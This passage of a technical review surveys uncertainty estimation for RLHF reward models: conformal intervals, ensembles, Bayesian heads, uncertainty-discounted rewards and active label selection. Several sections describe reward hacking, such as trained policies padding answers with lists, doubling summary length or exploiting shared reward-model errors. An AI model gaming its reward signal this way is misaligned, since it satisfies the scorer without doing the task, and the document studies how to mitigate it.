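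Fang and colleagues didn't have such answers from people, so they took a score from another reward model or from language-model judges and checked it against both thresholds. The scale they recover must therefore depend on how predictable that score is as well as on how much people disagree. Instead of the majority vote, they also trained on the share of annotators who preferred each response, which keeps a 3–2 split distinct from a 5–0 one. The method predicted preferences better than the alternatives on four data sets with divided votes.

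Other work uses the two kinds of variance interchangeably. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, train policies with a penalty that depends on each score's variance. In one experiment, the variance is the spread among ten reward models. In the others, they ask a language model to represent a diverse population and give a range of scores, wider where people would disagree, then calculate the variance from that range. More preference data could shrink the first variance but wouldn't affect the second, which is the language model's guess about how much people differ.

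### Modelling both kinds at once

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), Duan, Rong and colleagues try to represent noise and ignorance separately. Their score is a weighted sum, $r = \theta \cdot \Phi$, where $\theta$ describes how strongly a response shows each of about a thousand factors and $\Phi$ contains the factors' weights, which all responses share. The entries of both are non-negative and have probability distributions. The distribution of $\theta$ represents noise in judging one response, as $\beta$ does, and that of $\Phi$ represents doubt about what labellers value, as $\sigma$ does.

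Training raises the probability of the labels while penalising both distributions for moving away from their priors, which favour using few factors. A full Bayesian calculation would give the penalty on each response's $\theta$ a weight of 1. Duan and colleagues use 0.00001, which gave the best accuracy. With such a weak penalty, there is no reason to expect the learned spread of $\theta$ to be the right size.

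The model's scores improved. With a 2-billion-parameter starting model and 40,000 comparisons, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 64.5% to 72.5%, while an ensemble reached 65.2%. With an 8-billion-parameter model that was already strong, accuracy rose from 93.1% to 93.6%. On a test where the worse responses were deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.49 to 0.12. These tests measure the scores, not the error bars. The improvement might come mostly from ignoring superficial factors such as length, which doesn't require a correct estimate of uncertainty.

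### Intervals with a guarantee

Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval by checking it against held-out data. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply it to reward models that learn from numerical ratings, such as helpfulness scores, instead of comparisons.

The reward model outputs a series of quantiles. For example, 90% of ratings for a given response should fall below its 90% quantile. The training loss for that quantile penalizes each point of underestimation nine times as heavily as each point of overestimation. The median serves as the response's score, and the quantiles divide the scale into bands that should each contain the same share of ratings.

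The learned quantiles may be wrong, so the method holds out 20% of the training data to correct them. For each held-out response, it joins adjacent bands, always choosing the narrowest possible block, until the block covers the actual rating, and records how many bands this took. With 999 held-out responses and a target of 90%, it takes the 900th smallest count. Every new response then gets an interval made of that many bands.

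If a new response comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its count is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 900th, in which case the interval contains the rating. This guarantee holds even if the reward model is poor, although a poor model will produce wide intervals.

The interval predicts a rating, so it includes the noise in that rating and won't shrink to zero as data accumulate. A developer also can't tell from a wide interval whether people disagree or the model has learned little.

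The 90% is also an average over all responses. If cover letters make up nine-tenths of the data and mathematical proofs the rest, the intervals could contain 95% of the ratings for cover letters but only 45% of those for proofs. Pan and colleagues prove a stronger result for individual responses, but it holds only in the limit of a large held-out set and assumes that the learned quantiles approach the true ones, which may not happen for an unfamiliar kind of response.

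Their experiments kept the half of the test responses with the narrowest intervals and measured how well the scores predicted the ratings. On the HelpSteer data set, the scores explained 54% of the variation in ratings, compared with 53% for the best alternative, 40% for an ensemble, 37% for dropout and 36% for a random half without error bars. Narrow intervals therefore seem to identify responses that the model can score accurately. The test doesn't measure how often the intervals contain the rating.

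### An early test with a poor result

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested more directly whether an ensemble's disagreement shows where it is wrong. This is hard to test with real labels because a single label doesn't reveal the true probability that people prefer one response over another. They therefore trained one reward model on a full set of human comparisons between summaries and treated its predictions as the truth. They drew labels from those predictions, trained ensembles on part of the data, and measured how far each ensemble's prediction was from the known probability.

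Disagreement among ensemble members was only weakly related to error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42. Disagreement explained at most about 13% of the variation in error, and it also didn't help in choosing which comparisons to label.

Yet Gleave and Irving found that a model's predicted preferences were well calibrated against real human labels. When the model gave a summary a 70% chance of being preferred, people preferred it about 70% of the time. This held fairly well even for news articles, although the model had trained on summaries of Reddit posts. Calibration of this kind is a weak test of error bars, because a model can predict the right average for a group of pairs and still be wrong about every pair in it, as in the example at the end of the previous section.

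Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble's members were too similar. All of them started from the same pre-trained language model and differed only in their new random output layers and the samples of comparisons they were trained on.

Later results are mixed. Banerjee and colleagues trained ten reward models with identical settings on the same data and found that they scored a short answer about who created Superman very differently. But each model can have its own arbitrary zero for a prompt, so some of this spread may have no effect on preferences. Even real disagreement is useful only if it is larger where the errors are larger. *RewardUQ* addresses both problems by centring the scores and keeping ensemble members near different starting points. It doesn't repeat the test against known probabilities, so it can't show whether the correlation has risen above 0.36.

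### Four methods compared

*RewardUQ* compares the 20 small networks, the eight adapters, dropout and the Bayesian linear head under the same conditions. The starting models were general Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion. The Skywork models had already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. Because the adapters and dropout need more computing power, *RewardUQ* tests them only up to 4 billion parameters. The training data came from three sets of comparisons, UltraFeedback (62,000), Skywork (77,000) and Tulu 3 (273,000), and the test data came from RewardBench.

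They call a prediction confident if the two responses' intervals don't overlap. The main measure rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones:

$$\text{Score} = \frac{CT}{w + 0.2(1-w)} - \frac{CF}{(1-w) + 0.2w}$$

Here $w$ is the share of all predictions that are correct, $CT$ is the share that are confident and correct, and $CF$ is the share that are confident and wrong. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 comparisons right, 40 of them confidently, and is confidently wrong on two. That model scores 0.42. A model with the same accuracy and no error bars counts as confident in every prediction and scores 0.40. The measure therefore depends heavily on accuracy, and a good result doesn't by itself mean the error bars are good.

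The Bayesian linear head had the highest score in most settings but scored below the small networks when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The starting model's size and earlier training mattered more than the method. The Bayesian head and the small networks did much better on top of a Skywork reward model than on a general Qwen3 model, which makes sense because they can't change the features they receive. Adapters and dropout adjust the language model itself, so they depended less on the starting model and did better than the other two methods on general models. Increasing model size brought diminishing gains, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. As models grew, confident wrong predictions became rarer, but more slowly than confident correct ones became more common.

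All four methods looked similarly well calibrated, perhaps partly because the researchers had already discarded settings that were poorly calibrated on validation data. In the two sizes they examined most closely, predicted preferences were off by less than 10 percentage points on average, and the error in the bounds was below 1 point. There were exceptions, including a sharp rise in the bound error for the small networks on the 32-billion-parameter model.

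The bound error is also easy to keep low. It groups comparisons by their predicted upper limit and counts only how far the actual win rate exceeds that limit. Bounds of 0% and 100% would have zero error. So would calibrated predictions with the same error bar around every score, even though those bars don't show which scores are more reliable. A constant error bar would be a useful baseline, but it isn't one of the four methods.

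The intervals also mean different things for different methods. The researchers used two standard deviations on each side for the small networks and dropout, and half a standard deviation for the Bayesian head. If the errors followed a bell curve with the stated standard deviation, the first interval would contain the true score about 95% of the time and the second only about 38%.

Finally, the bounds ignore covariance because they combine a separate interval for each score. Suppose the gap is 1 in the earlier Welsh example, where each score was uncertain by about 2 but the gap by only 0.2. Combining the scores' one-standard-deviation error bars gives a preference probability between 5% and 99%, so the comparison counts as unconfident. Using the gap's own uncertainty gives 69% to 77%. An ensemble could avoid this problem by calculating the gap for each member and measuring the spread of those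 gaps. The Bayesian head could apply its formula to the difference in features. Both calculations take little compute, and they might change how the four methods rank.

### Calibration doesn't carry over to a trained policy

A calibration test applies only to responses like those in the test. Policy training favours responses that score highly, which changes the mix of responses the reward model has to score. This selection can make an interval unreliable even if the policy never writes anything new.

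Suppose a reward model's score is a response's true quality plus an independent error, and quality and error each have a standard deviation of 1. An interval that extends 1.64 on each side of the score contains the true quality for 90% of responses. If we keep only the 1% of responses with the highest scores, fewer than 40% of their intervals contain the true quality, because a response is much more likely to reach the top if the model has overrated it.

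The conformal guarantee fails here because the selected responses no longer come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. A stronger guarantee, that the interval is correct for each kind of response separately, would still hold after selection, because choosing a response by its text doesn't change how people would rate it. But this requires accurate quantiles for whatever the policy writes, and training moves the policy away from the text on which the reward model learned those quantiles.

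Pan and colleagues acknowledge that severe changes of this kind could make their intervals unreliable, and they don't test a trained policy. *RewardUQ* leaves one out too, to assess the quality of the estimates without the complications of policy training. Its results on RewardBench therefore can't show whether the error bars would widen as a policy found responses that the reward model overrates.

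A developer could collect new human ratings of the current policy's responses and recalibrate on those. The new intervals would be valid until the next round of training changed the policy's responses.

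## Does discounting uncertain rewards prevent over-optimisation?

Suppose a policy writes 100 equally good cover letters, and the reward model scores each one with an independent error with standard deviation 1. If we keep the highest-scoring letter, its score is 2.5 too high on average. The reward model overrates letters as often as it underrates them, but the top score almost always belongs to a letter it overrated. This selection effect grows slowly with the number of candidates, averaging 0.6 for two letters, 1.5 for ten and 3.9 for 10,000.

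Policy training has a similar effect because it makes high-scoring responses more likely. If training continues too long, the reward-model score can keep rising while true quality stalls or falls, which is called over-optimisation. One remedy is to trust a score less when its error bar is wide.

### Why quality can fall

If the letters also differ in quality, a high score reflects some of both quality and error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the split. If quality and error both follow bell curves, a letter's expected lead over the average is its lead in score multiplied by

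$$\frac{\text{Var(quality)}}{\text{Var(quality)} + \text{Var(error)}}$$

When quality and scoring error have equal variances, a letter that scores 3 above average is only 1.5 better on average. Higher-scoring letters are still better on average, so this effect alone can't make quality fall. Subtracting an error bar wouldn't help, because every letter has the same one and the ranking would stay the same.

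Choosing the best-scoring response from a larger sample can lower quality if the reward model's errors are much larger on some responses than on others. Suppose ordinary letters have an average quality of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model's error on them has a standard deviation of 0.5. One letter in 100 is a string of buzzwords with a quality of −1, and the model's error on these has a standard deviation of 3. The best-scoring letter out of 10 is nearly always an ordinary one, and its average quality is about 1.3. Among 10,000 letters, about 100 are strings of buzzwords, and the reward model probably overrates at least one of them by 7 or so. A string of buzzwords then gets the top score 98% of the time, and the average quality of the top-scoring letter drops to about −0.9, which is worse than picking a letter at random.

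### Two ways to discount

Rating systems discount for uncertainty in two ways, both of which reward-model researchers have reinvented. TrueSkill's leaderboard subtracts three standard deviations from a player's mean skill estimate. Glicko's factor $g$ gives a result less weight if the opponent's rating is uncertain.

The two methods can disagree. Suppose the responses to a prompt have an average score of 2, and their true quality has a standard deviation of 1. The table compares subtracting half the error variance from each score (a choice explained below) with pulling each score toward the average by the ratio above.

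| Response | Score | Error (standard deviation) | After subtraction | After pulling toward the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.88 | 2.31 |
| B | 2.5 | 0.3 | 2.46 | 2.46 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.13 | 1.69 |
| D | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.96 | 1.08 |

Both methods move B above A. C and D have the same raw score, but subtraction ranks C below D and reweighting ranks it above. Subtraction lowers a score because it is uncertain, whereas reweighting raises an unreliable low score because the response is probably closer to average than the score suggests.

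If the assumed spread of quality and errors is right, pulling scores toward the average removes the selection effect completely, because each adjusted score equals the response's expected quality. The priors in TrueSkill and in a Bayesian linear head already pull their mean scores in this way. Any further subtraction is a precaution in case the model is wrong.

### One formula for three kinds of subtraction

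Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine an ensemble's scores for a response:

- the mean of the members' scores
- the lowest score, which they call worst-case optimisation
- the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance of the members' scores

As the kettle example showed, the members' scores need a common zero for each prompt before the last two make sense.

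Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. They start with a distribution $p$ of plausible rewards for a response and imagine an adversary who can replace it with a less favourable distribution $Q$. The adversary pays $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the two. The cautious score is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

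$$\tilde r = \min_Q \big\{ \text{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, \text{KL}(Q \,\|\, p) \big\} = -\beta \log \text{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

If $p$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the adversary's best move is to slide the whole curve down by $\sigma^2/\beta$. That lowers the expected reward by $\sigma^2/\beta$ and costs $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which leaves

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

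This is the variance penalty with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$. If $\beta$ is very large, the penalty stops the adversary from changing the probabilities, and the formula gives the mean. If $\beta$ is close to zero, changes are barely penalised, so the adversary puts all the probability on the ensemble's lowest score, which gives the worst-case rule.

With $\beta = 1$, response A in the table gets $3.0 - 2.25/2 = 1.88$ and response B gets $2.5 - 0.09/2 = 2.46$, so B now ranks above A. The same is true for any $\beta$ below about 2.2. Hahami and colleagues set $\beta$ equal to the coefficient of the KL penalty that keeps the policy near its starting model, although they note that the two could differ. With that choice, lowering the coefficient gives the policy more freedom to move and also increases the discount for uncertainty.

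In the buzzword example, the same formula subtracts 4.5 from the score of each string of buzzwords and 0.125 from the score of each ordinary letter. Among 10,000 candidates, a string of buzzwords then has the highest discounted score only about 6% of the time, and the average quality of the top-scoring candidate rises from −0.9 to about 3.2. This assumes that the reward model accurately estimates the size of its errors on each kind of letter.

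The bell-curve version can go badly wrong when an ensemble is split. Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response 3 and the other two score it −1, for a mean of 2.2:

| $\beta$ | Exact formula | Bell-curve version |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.90 | 1.94 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −2.92 |

In the last row, the bell-curve version gives a lower score than any model in the ensemble. Hahami and colleagues still recommend this version for small ensembles, because a single low score can dominate the exact formula. But they calculate that a variance estimated from five members has a typical error of 71%.

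The derivation doesn't prove that caution is right, because the minus sign comes from assuming an adversary. Hahami and colleagues also start from a Bayesian view of policy training with no adversary, and get the same bell-curve formula with a plus sign. Uncertainty then raises a response's score, and A gets 4.1. The paper has no experiments testing how well the adversarial assumption works.

### Giving doubtful scores less influence

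Pan and colleagues, whose conformal intervals the previous section described, use reweighting instead. They build on a version of the group-based training method described earlier. This version subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the response.

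In their example, a prompt asks for a brief and practical tip. A concise, useful answer scores 8, and a long one full of bold type and buzzwords scores 20. The four responses have an average score of 9, which gives the padded answer an advantage of +1.66 and the useful one an advantage of −0.15, so training discourages the useful answer.

Pan and colleagues convert the width of each score's interval into a noise variance $n_i$. They subtract the average noise variance from the group's total variance, and treat the remainder, $s^2$, as real variation in quality. The new advantage is

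$$A_i = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + n_i} \cdot \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

The first factor has the same form as Glicko's $g^2 = 315^2/(315^2 + RD^2)$. But the 315 in Glicko represents outcome noise, while $s$ measures real differences between responses.

Suppose the estimated noise has a standard deviation of 10 for the padded answer and 1 for the other three. Then $s^2$ is about 18, and the padded answer's advantage falls from 1.66 to 0.40. But the useful answer's advantage gets worse, from −0.15 to −0.22, because the method still compares it with the plain average of 9, which the padded answer's high score inflated. If the average also gave less weight to uncertain scores, it would be about 6.1, and the useful answer would have a positive advantage.

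Pan and colleagues also seem too cautious when they convert intervals to noise. A 90% interval for a bell curve is 3.29 standard deviations wide, but they divide its full width by 1.645, which makes the noise variance four times too large. If the average noise variance exceeds the group's total variance, $s$ drops almost to zero and the policy learns almost nothing from that group.

In the test described earlier, Pan and colleagues' method made a small gain on HelpSteer. It also explained 79% of the variation in ratings on UltraFeedback, compared with 77% for the best alternative, and 98.5% on a set of safety ratings, compared with 95.5%. Pan and colleagues claim in their abstract that the method reduces reward hacking, in which the policy exploits errors in the reward model. They didn't train a policy in the reported experiments, so the results can't support that claim.

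Banerjee and colleagues change the KL penalty instead of the advantage. They multiply each response's term in the penalty by the variance of its score, so raising or lowering the probability of a response with an uncertain score incurs a larger penalty. An uncertain score therefore has little influence whether it is high or low, just as a game against an opponent with an uncertain rating has little influence on a player's Glicko rating.

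### Tests with a stand-in for people

Measuring over-optimisation takes a large number of human labels, so most experiments use a large reward model in place of people. Gao and colleagues established this design. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and used most of them to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a small model's scores, either by picking the best of $n$ responses or by reinforcement learning, and checked the results with the large model.

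The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fit the large model's score:

$$R_{\text{best of } n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constant $a$ describes the early gain and $b$ how quickly errors overtake it. For best-of-$n$, quality peaks at $d = a/(2b)$. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, and more training data also helped. The usual KL penalty had only the same effect as stopping early, because the true score depended on how far the policy had moved and not on the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They attribute the eventual fall in quality mainly to responses unlike the reward model's training data.

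Coste and colleagues added discounts to this design. They used a 7-billion-parameter stand-in, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, and ensembles of five reward models. In one version, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement.

When the policy picked the best of up to 12,500 responses, all three ensemble rules (plain mean, worst-case and variance-penalised) beat a single reward model. The final true score was up to about 30% higher with clean labels and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. Of these rules, only the plain mean over-optimised, and only with noisy labels. In reinforcement learning, the worst-case and variance-penalised rules reduced over-optimisation but needed a KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

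The plain mean also improved best-of-$n$ results, so much of that gain came from averaging. Averaging five models with independent errors would reduce the overrating in the opening example from 2.5 to 1.1 without any discount. The discount itself prevented the late decline. During reinforcement learning with noisy labels, the variance among the models grew about 2.5-fold under the plain mean but only about 20% under the variance penalty. This suggests that, under the plain mean, the policy was exploiting responses on which the models disagreed.

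### Errors that every model shares

Eisenstein and colleagues trained their reward models on human-labelled data and got less encouraging results. They pre-trained five language models at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times for each task. On familiar data, the resulting reward models were almost equally accurate. But when two models with different pre-training each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. Models that shared their pre-training agreed more often, so ensembles of them were less diverse.

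The extra diversity helped. With the largest reward models, summaries chosen by an ensemble with varied pre-training beat the starting policy's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble that varied only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for a single model. The plain mean usually matched or nearly matched the cautious rules, and taking the minimum was generally worse. Here too, averaging seems to have mattered more than discounting.

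During reinforcement learning, the policy exploited errors that averaging couldn't remove. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of preferred responses and about 8% of rejected ones contained lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's responses did. Summaries doubled in length, and so did the amount of text they copied from the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy, the policy wrote short summaries and left out numbers. All the reward models scored these changes as improvements, so the penalty for disagreement was small.

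A larger ensemble doesn't solve this. Suppose each model's error on a response has a shared part with a standard deviation of 0.8 and a private part with a standard deviation of 0.6. Disagreement between the models reflects only the private part. Averaging five models reduces the standard deviation of the total error from 1 to 0.84, and averaging a thousand still leaves 0.8. Dana and Eli's shared error cancelled in the gap between their ratings because it affected both players equally. An error that all the models make about one response doesn't cancel this way, because the other responses' scores don't contain it.

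Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but that far from the training data all their members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They expect dropout to have the same weakness.

The choice of judge also affected how much over-optimisation appeared. One judge was a larger reward model trained on the same labels, and the other was a general language model that had not been trained on them. The general model found more cases where further training made responses worse. A judge that shares the reward models' mistakes scores those mistakes as improvements, which may also make the results of Gao and Coste look better than they would with human judges.

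### More reliable, but no better on average

Banerjee and colleagues tested whether their method makes bad outcomes less likely. In one experiment, they trained 80 policies with their variance-weighted penalty and 80 with the ordinary one. They used an ensemble of ten reward models, with a larger reward model as the stand-in for true quality. The average true reward was 0.34 with the weighted penalty and 0.31 with the ordinary one, a difference small enough to be chance. But the share of policies that ended up worse than the starting model fell from 29% with the ordinary penalty to 5% with the weighted one.

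They didn't compare this with a stronger ordinary KL penalty, which might also have made the outcomes more consistent. In six further experiments using the language-model score ranges described earlier, the share of worse policies fell by 5 to 29 percentage points. The training reward in these experiments was a random draw from each range and the true reward was its midpoint, so the noise was independent and the method used its exact size. These conditions are ideal for a discount and exclude the shared errors that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

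The benefit also shrank when responses differed less in how uncertain they were. Outcome variance under ordinary training was 4.5 times that under the weighted penalty when scores ran from 1 to 100, but only 1.8 times when they ran from 1 to 10. Individual error bars in rating systems also help less when the uncertainties are similar.

Another option is to limit how far the policy moves overall. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* derives a ceiling on the average gain in true quality,

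$$\text{gain} \le \sigma_q\sqrt{2\,\min\{D,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma_q$ is the standard deviation of quality, $D$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Picking the best of 100 corresponds to a $D$ of 3.6, so the ceiling is 2.7 standard deviations, just above the 2.5 that perfect scores would achieve. The formula implies that $D$ should grow with the logarithm of $M$. A smaller $D$ wastes data, while a larger one risks over-optimisation.

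More data raises this ceiling very slowly. If every response is relevant to every prompt, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter stand-in, the best true score each reward model could achieve followed the predicted curve closely ($R^2 = 0.992$ for the smallest models), although a plain logarithm fitted those models almost as well (0.990). This kind of limit depends on the total amount of evidence but, like a single $K$, is the same for a familiar cover letter and a comic strip.

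Keeping a policy close to its starting point can also increase reward hacking later. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative training on fixed data had this effect when the policy went on to train on its own new responses.

### Tests with people

There is much less evidence from human judges. Duan and colleagues trained a policy with their Bayesian reward model, and two experts compared its responses with the untuned model's on 50 prompts without knowing which model wrote each response. On average, the trained policy won 51% of the comparisons, tied 18% and lost 31%. One expert favoured it by 52% to 42%, the other by 50% to 20%. The average lead of 20 points has a standard error of roughly 9 to 13 points, depending on how often the experts agreed. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the trained policy led the untuned model by about 28 points on the full benchmark.

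This test can't show whether uncertainty helped, because people didn't compare the policy with one trained on an ordinary reward model. Standard benchmarks gave mixed results. The average of the eight scores listed for each model rose from 67.5% to 75.0% for one policy, mostly because of large gains on two tests, and from 62.1% to 62.3% for another. The paper reports larger improvements because its averages for the untuned models are lower than the listed scores imply.

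None of the other experiments in this section used people to judge a trained policy. The evidence that discounts reduce over-optimisation therefore comes from substitutes for human judgement. The clearest failures appeared when the reward models had learned from human labels.

### What caution costs

Discounting can also lower quality, as responses A and B show with their scores of 3.0 and 2.5. If their errors are independent and unbiased, A has a 63% chance of being better, and choosing B loses 0.5 points of quality on average. That loss is hard to justify for a user who wants one answer and can easily ask for another. Discounting makes more sense when a policy searches through thousands of responses, because a few with large errors will then almost certainly rank at the top.

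Discounting uncertain rewards mainly hurts unusual responses. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts an uncertainty estimate from the reward when picking the best of $N$ responses, because a reward model may be accurate only for typical ones. This would lower the score of the string of buzzwords, but it could also lower the score of a comic strip that an employer would have loved. Coste and colleagues likewise warn that the worst-case rule can reduce performance because it is so conservative. A low score from one model is enough to rule out a response that all the others score highly.

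A new TrueSkill player can climb the leaderboard by playing, because games narrow the error bar on their rating. But when a comic strip's reward is discounted for uncertainty, training makes the policy less likely to write another one. Labellers then rarely get to compare comic strips with ordinary letters, so the error bar that caused the discount stays wide.

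## Does uncertainty show which comparisons to collect?

A developer can break that cycle by deliberately showing labellers comic strips. Gaming services make a similar choice when they match players, and TrueSkill uses the uncertainty in players' ratings to do this.

### Fair matches and informative matches

For two players, TrueSkill calculates a match quality between 0 and 1:

$$q = \sqrt{\frac{2\beta^2}{c^2}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\mu_i - \mu_j)^2}{2c^2}\right), \qquad c^2 = 2\beta^2 + \sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2$$

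Herbrich and colleagues derived match quality by dividing the chance of a draw by the highest possible chance, with a draw margin close to zero. Quality is 1 if both players' skills are equal and known exactly. It falls if the mean skill estimates differ or the skills are uncertain. When they replayed Halo 2's head-to-head games and kept only those above a quality threshold, even players with very few games mostly had between a 35% and a 65% chance of winning.

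They also remark that a good match is one whose result is hard to predict, so looking for fair matches and looking for informative ones amount to the same thing. We can check this with Xbox Live's settings, giving established players a $\sigma$ of 1:

| Match | Favorite's chance | Match quality | Average fall in variance after the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two established players, equal means | 50% | 0.97 | 1.7% each |
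| Two established players, means 5 points apart | 80% | 0.69 | 1.3% each |
| Newcomer against established player, equal means | 50% | 0.57 | 42% for the newcomer, 0.6% for the other |
| Two newcomers | 50% | 0.45 | 25% each |

The remark holds for the two matches between established players, where the fairer game is also slightly more informative. It fails when uncertainty differs between matches. The match with the highest quality adds almost no information about either player's skill, while the match between the two newcomers has the lowest quality and adds a lot. Its quality is low because one newcomer may be far stronger than the other. The game would then be dull, but the result would still be useful for estimating their skills.

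### How much one comparison can teach

In 1956 the statistician D. V. Lindley proposed measuring the value of an experiment by how much information it should provide. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, apply his measure to preference labels. If $p$ is the chance that the first response wins, which is itself uncertain, then

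$$\text{expected information} = H\big(\text{E}[p]\big) - \text{E}\big[H(p)\big]$$

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

$H$ measures how unpredictable a result is. It is 1 bit for a 50% forecast and 0 when the result is certain. The first term is the unpredictability now, and the second is the average unpredictability that would remain if we knew the gap exactly. Their difference is the unpredictability that comes from not knowing the gap.

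Here is the expected information for four pairs, assuming the Bradley-Terry model and a bell curve of plausible gaps:

| Expected gap | Standard deviation of the gap | Forecast | Unpredictability (bits) | Expected information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.002 |
| 0 | 2 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 88% | 0.53 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 2 | 78% | 0.77 | 0.25 |

The top two rows have the same forecast, but a comparison in the second row has about 185 times as much expected information. Even the lopsided pair in the last row has far more than the evenly matched pair in the first. When the standard deviation $s$ is small, the expected information is about $p(1-p)\,s^2/(2\ln 2)$, where $p$ is the forecast. Doubling $s$ therefore quadruples the expected information, while moving the forecast from 50% to 90% only lowers $p(1-p)$ from 0.25 to 0.09.

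### Choosing which labels to buy

Gleave and Irving estimate that 100,000 comparisons, at five minutes each, would take one person more than four years of full-time work. Developers would therefore like to collect only the most useful comparisons, an approach called active learning.

The simplest rule is to label pairs with a small gap between their predicted rewards. This rule needs no error bars, and *RewardUQ* classes it separately because the rule doesn't model uncertainty about the rewards. Another rule picks the pairs whose predicted preferences vary most across an ensemble, and a third picks the pairs with the highest expected information.

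Suppose every ensemble member predicts 50% for one pair, while for a second pair half predict 10% and half predict 90%. The small-gap rule ranks these pairs equally. The other two rules both choose the second pair, where the members disagree and the expected information is 0.53 bits, compared with 0 for the first.

To show which comparisons to collect, uncertainty has to be about the difference between two responses' scores. Two Welsh explanations can each have a very uncertain score even when the difference between their scores is well known, so a rule that picks the two most uncertain responses could waste a label on comparing them.

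In 2017, Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and kept those on which three reward models disagreed most. They compared this with choosing pairs at random, using 700 simulated labels for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. Choosing by disagreement made performance worse on some tasks, but by Gleave and Irving's count it helped on about three quarters of the tasks.

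The timing of the labels also seemed to matter. When the researchers collected them all at the start of training, the policy for the game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

### Results with human labels

Gleave and Irving started with 92,858 pairs of summaries that people had already compared, and revealed up to 4,096 of the labels to a 417-million-parameter reward model. To choose each label, they drew 16 pairs at random and used a rule to select the most promising one. They tried the small-gap rule, the disagreement rule and Thompson sampling, which picks one ensemble member at random and takes the pair containing the summary that member scores highest. None of these beat picking pairs at random.

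They suspect that the small-gap rule selected noisy pairs rather than informative ones. If labellers split evenly over two explanations of vaccines because they want different things, the predicted gap stays near zero however many labels we collect, so the rule keeps selecting similar pairs. An ensemble should avoid this problem, since its members can all learn to predict 50% and so agree. But as described earlier, the ensemble's disagreement was only weakly related to its errors, so it was a poor guide to what the model had yet to learn.

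Developers buy labels in batches, and Melo and colleagues also found on the same data that a rule that scores each pair separately can fill a batch with near-duplicates. Suppose a batch contains 96 pairs, each differing only by one joke, and the weight for a joke has a standard deviation of 1. Scored separately, each label is expected to provide 0.135 bits, for a total of 13 bits. Together, the labels provide only a little over 2 bits, because after the first few, the rest mostly repeat what the model has already learned.

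The 92,858 pairs came from only about 14,000 prompts. When Melo and colleagues chose batches by expected information alone, about 70% of the prompts in each batch were distinct, and on Reddit posts the method did no better than random selection. They then added a bonus for prompts unlike those already labelled. With the bonus, the method needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict preferences equally well on Reddit posts, and 68% fewer on news articles, which were not in the training data. The saving on Reddit posts was about the same with underlying language models of 7, 70 and 140 billion parameters.

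This is the best result here with human labels, but the error bars account for only part of it, because removing either the information score or the diversity bonus made the method worse. Melo and colleagues measured only how well the reward model predicted preferences and did not train a policy with it.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) presents a way to track uncertainty with less computation. Instead of tracking uncertainty in every weight of a network, the method keeps a distribution over a small set of directions in the weights. It updates this distribution as new labels arrive, using an extended Kalman filter, a relative of the method behind Glicko. It can then draw many plausible reward models from the distribution and use them to choose the next comparison.

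### Larger savings with simulated labellers

The biggest reported savings come from experiments in which a large reward model supplies the labels. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), a small language model, Gemini Nano, generated 100 responses to each prompt. A selection rule picked two, and a simulated labeller built on the larger Gemini Pro labelled them. The researchers measured success by having the reward model trained on these labels pick the best of 100 new responses.

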